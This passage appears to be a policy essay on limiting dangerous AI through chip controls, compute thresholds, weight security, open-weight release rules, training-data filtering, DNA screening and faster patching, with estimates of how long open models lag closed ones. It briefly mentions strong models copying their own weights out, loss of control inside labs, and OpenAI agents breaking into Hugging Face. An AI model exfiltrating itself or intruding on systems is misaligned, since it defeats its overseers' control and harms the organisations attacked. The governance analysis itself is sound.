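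The comparison with uranium works fairly well for chips, because they are physical objects made in a handful of factories. It works badly for model weights, because anyone who has them can make another copy with only disk space, whereas every bomb needs its own uranium. Limits on chips and weights could hold back threats that need a data centre. They can prevent the other threats only if nobody publishes a model capable enough to enable them.

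### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The main examples are the EU's AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26 (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, such as assessing risks or publishing safety information, but these laws don't make the models run slower.

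Thresholds direct attention to the companies where new dangers usually appear first, so they are most useful against threats that need the strongest models, such as attacks on well-protected networks. They are less useful against loss of control inside a laboratory. Ord points out that the EU's duties apply only once a company puts a model on the European market, and it can use the model in its own research long before then.

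Strong open models can also fall under the line. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. GPT-4 took 3.6 times as many in 2023 but scores 126 on Epoch's capability index, against 148 for K2.5. (The EU can also designate a model because of what it can do, whatever its training cost.)

A user can make up for some missing training with extra inference. Ord cites an estimate that increasing inference on a task tenfold improves results as much as increasing training 3 to 10 times. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times the normal inference. That requires each tenfold increase in inference to be worth a 5.6-fold increase in training. If each were worth only a threefold increase, the model would perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is still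 above the EU's threshold.

Using 10,000 times the inference on a 2,000-token answer means generating 20 million tokens. That would take 11 days on the workstation and nearly two years with K3 on a laptop. Someone with one very important question might wait 11 days, but nobody could run a bot network this way. Ord also notes that extra inference often stops helping well before it reaches 10,000 times the original amount.

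### Stolen weights and the cost of running them

Ord's argument about stolen and open weights also starts from the idea that more inference can substitute for more training. Until 2024, developers improved models mainly by training larger ones. Then OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could also do better by computing for longer on each question. Ord considers what would happen if training stalled at about the level of GPT-5 and further gains came from using 100 times as much inference.

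A given stock of chips could then run only a hundredth as many copies of a model. The first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, and customers with more money would get better answers. A thief who took the weights would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for inference, which would now be most of the total cost. Stolen weights would therefore be worth much less to anyone who needed to run the model at scale, and open weights would matter less for the same reason.

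But the change would help someone who has only a few high-value questions. They could afford the extra inference, and more models would become good enough to answer them. Ord gives the example of someone seeking information for chemical or biological weapons.

The workstation shows how differently a hundredfold increase affects the two kinds of user. Writing 10,000 phishing emails of 230 tokens would go from 30 hours to four months, whereas a single 2,000-token answer would go from 93 seconds to 2.6 hours. Even K3 on a laptop could finish that answer in a week. (A phisher would simply turn the extra reasoning off, since a decent email doesn't need it.)

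Models have kept improving without extra inference, but the reassuring part of this argument assumes that training has stalled. Scores collected by Epoch AI for three models from the French company Mistral allow a rough comparison. Mistral Small 2, with 22 billion parameters, scored 38% on graduate-level science questions in September 2024. Nine months later, Mistral Small 3.2 scored 51% with 24 billion parameters and no long reasoning. Magistral Small, a reasoning model of the same size released the same month, scored 64%. Better training and longer reasoning each added 13 points, though this is only one company and one test.

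Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December 2026, uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, while the earlier Qwen3.8-27B uses all 27 billion. The new model scores 25 on Artificial Analysis' index and the old one 20, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). The new model therefore gets better results with less computation, unless it generates about nine times as many tokens as the old one.

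Open and stolen weights therefore still matter to people who need a large volume of output. The worrying part of Ord's argument applies even if training keeps producing better models, because a patient person gains from better models as well as from longer reasoning.

Ord also considers companies that use the extra inference during training, as DeepMind did with the Go program AlphaGo Zero. A neural network suggested moves, and a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search found, then repeated the process many times with the improved network. The final program had a rating of 5,185 with the search. Most of the computing had happened in training, and the network kept enough of the benefit to reach 3,055 without the search, about the level of the best human players.

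Ord thinks it is unclear whether this will work for language models. If it does, a company could use slow, compute-intensive reasoning to train a model that answers well right away. A stolen copy of the weights would then be valuable to everyone, including people who need to run the model at scale.

Securing a closed model's weights delays a thief only until a comparable open model is available to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. By that measure, stealing a publicly available closed model puts the thief about three months ahead of where they would be if they waited for an open one. Stealing an unreleased model could put them much further ahead. Weight security is therefore most useful for preventing theft of the strongest unreleased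 models and for stopping those models from copying themselves out. It does nothing about threats for which today's open models are already capable enough.

### Restricting open-weight release

A rule against releasing the strongest models openly would slow threats that open models can't yet carry out, such as intrusions into hardened networks. It could also stop future open models from giving more help with biological weapons than current ones do. It would not prevent most fraud, phishing and bot accounts, because people already have models that can do much of that work, and nobody can recall them.

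One country acting alone would achieve little. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The best American open model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, so a purely American ban would not affect the best open model. If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models instead, the best open model's lag behind the closed leaders would roughly double. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

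Mozilla argues for open release partly by citing projects that no large company would have found profitable. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Mozilla also argues from price, having found that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three index points at 60% of the cost. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can adapt open models to their needs, but they can also remove the safeguards.

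Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the same article, the critic Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware crew can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

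Software flaws are fixed slowly, which supports Papadatos's argument, at least for organisations with few technical staff. Hugging Face is a good counterexample, but it is an AI company and unusually well placed to use such a model.

The two sides are also partly talking about different models. A cassava app fits on a phone, so a limit on the most capable models would not affect it. The same limit would remove the cheap competitor to the closed leaders and the model that Hugging Face used. It would also do little about fraud, which people can commit with small models. A rule aimed at the strongest models therefore makes sense mainly if the extra danger from intrusion and biology outweighs those losses, and nobody has measured the danger or the losses well enough to tell. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

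### How long the delay lasts

A limit on chips or weights works until a good enough model runs on machines that people can still get. Researchers have measured how long this takes in several ways, all imperfect.

The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open models in early 2026 depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must actually score higher, the lag rises to six months. Epoch thinks its method may also understate the gap, because laboratories keep some of their best models unreleased and open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public ones. For hacking, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*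 found a similar one.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December only because 29 days had passed. Measuring on release day therefore gives the smallest lag.

Forecasts from a single benchmark have done poorly. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index. Dborin had doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months.

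Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on one gaming card lag frontier models by 6 to 12 months, based on four measures. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two question sets, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The longer lag on human votes fits the suspicion that developers tune small models to the standard tests, though voters have biases too.

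A second weakness of Epoch's estimate is its treatment of memory. Epoch assumed 4-bit weights and a text of 8,000 tokens. Under these assumptions, a 32 GB card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs more than twice as much memory for the stored text, which lowers the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters. Many of the scores also came from uncompressed models that wouldn't fit on the card. But Epoch left out offloading, so a patient owner can run a better model than Epoch estimated.

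As of September 2026, the best model for a single graphics card was 23 points below the top of Artificial Analysis' index, according to Mozilla. Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December, scores three points less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and runs on a single card, according to Europa Press' *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). 凤凰网 says it needs 18 GB of memory, about what 35 billion parameters take up at 4 bits each. The published score is probably for an uncompressed version nearly four times that size.

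This model reads only about 1.6 GB of parameters per token, so the bandwidth formula gives a ceiling of about 170 tokens per second on the 64 GB MacBook Pro. K3 reached less than half of its own ceiling on that laptop, but even 85 tokens per second, half of this model's ceiling, is far more than a telephone call needs.

The third measure keeps the hardware nearly constant. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that runs at 5 tokens per second or more on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had at most 128 GB of memory throughout the period.

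| Date | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

This is close to a natural experiment on hardware limits. If a law had capped laptop memory at 128 GB in May 2024, people could still have run every one of these models. Memory bandwidth rose by about half over the period, which made the models run faster but didn't affect whether they fit in memory.

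The size of the improvement is less certain. The scores come from full-precision models on hosted services. The article estimates that 4-bit compression lowers scores by 1 to 3 points, and that V4 Flash loses somewhat more because the laptop stores most of it at about 2 bits. The dip to 14 must be a mistake, since Qwen 2.5 still fit on the laptop in March 2025. The record also leaves out QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from that month that nearly matched the later gpt-oss-20B in Epoch's data, so the rise to 33 was probably more gradual than the record shows. The newer models also reason at length before answering, so the same laptop takes longer per answer than it did in 2024.

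The article's claim that laptop "intelligence" doubles every 10.7 months shouldn't be taken literally, because a doubled score doesn't mean a model is twice as capable. The article predicts a score of 75 by May 2027, but its doubling time gives 102. The series of scores also can't simply be extended into late 2026. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 in May, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 20 in December, presumably because Artificial Analysis has made the index harder.

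These measures suggest that limits that rely on the best models being too large for private machines last about a year, and less against someone willing to wait for a large model to answer.

### Protections that work at any speed

Other protections don't depend on how fast the attacker's machine is. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on text with material about biological threats filtered out. These models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about those threats, but equally well on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

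That resistance is important for open models because their users can train away refusals. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Results from such small models also may not hold for one 400 times as large. Nobody can filter a model after its release, and the strongest open models already know plenty of sensitive biology, judging by their scores on pathogen questions. Much of what the novices in the Active Site trial needed was ordinary laboratory technique, which a filter would have to leave in.

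Where filtering works, it lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the earlier invented example with 14 days of laboratory work per attempt, halving that chance from one in four to one in eight adds about 56 days to the average time per success, while replacing the workstation with the laptop adds one day.

Screening DNA orders protects at a later stage. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, and a faster model doesn't get an order through these checks any sooner. In the earlier example, slow hardware cut a well-advised novice's chance of success from 20% to 12.5%. Screening that stopped nine attempts in ten would cut it from 20% to 2%, if the people stopped couldn't buy elsewhere. That is hard to ensure, because a single supplier that doesn't screen can undo much of the benefit.

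For software, the equivalent protection is faster patching. An open-source project often publishes the repaired code before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open model GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

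If GLM-5.3 costs about as much as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's tests, $1,000 buys about 2.2 billion tokens. Assuming 1% of those tokens are output and 97% are cached input, the workstation would take about 13 days to process them, and K3 on a laptop would take about five years. A browser maker that shipped each fix to users within a week of publishing it would finish before the workstation did, but someone who rented faster chips could still finish first.
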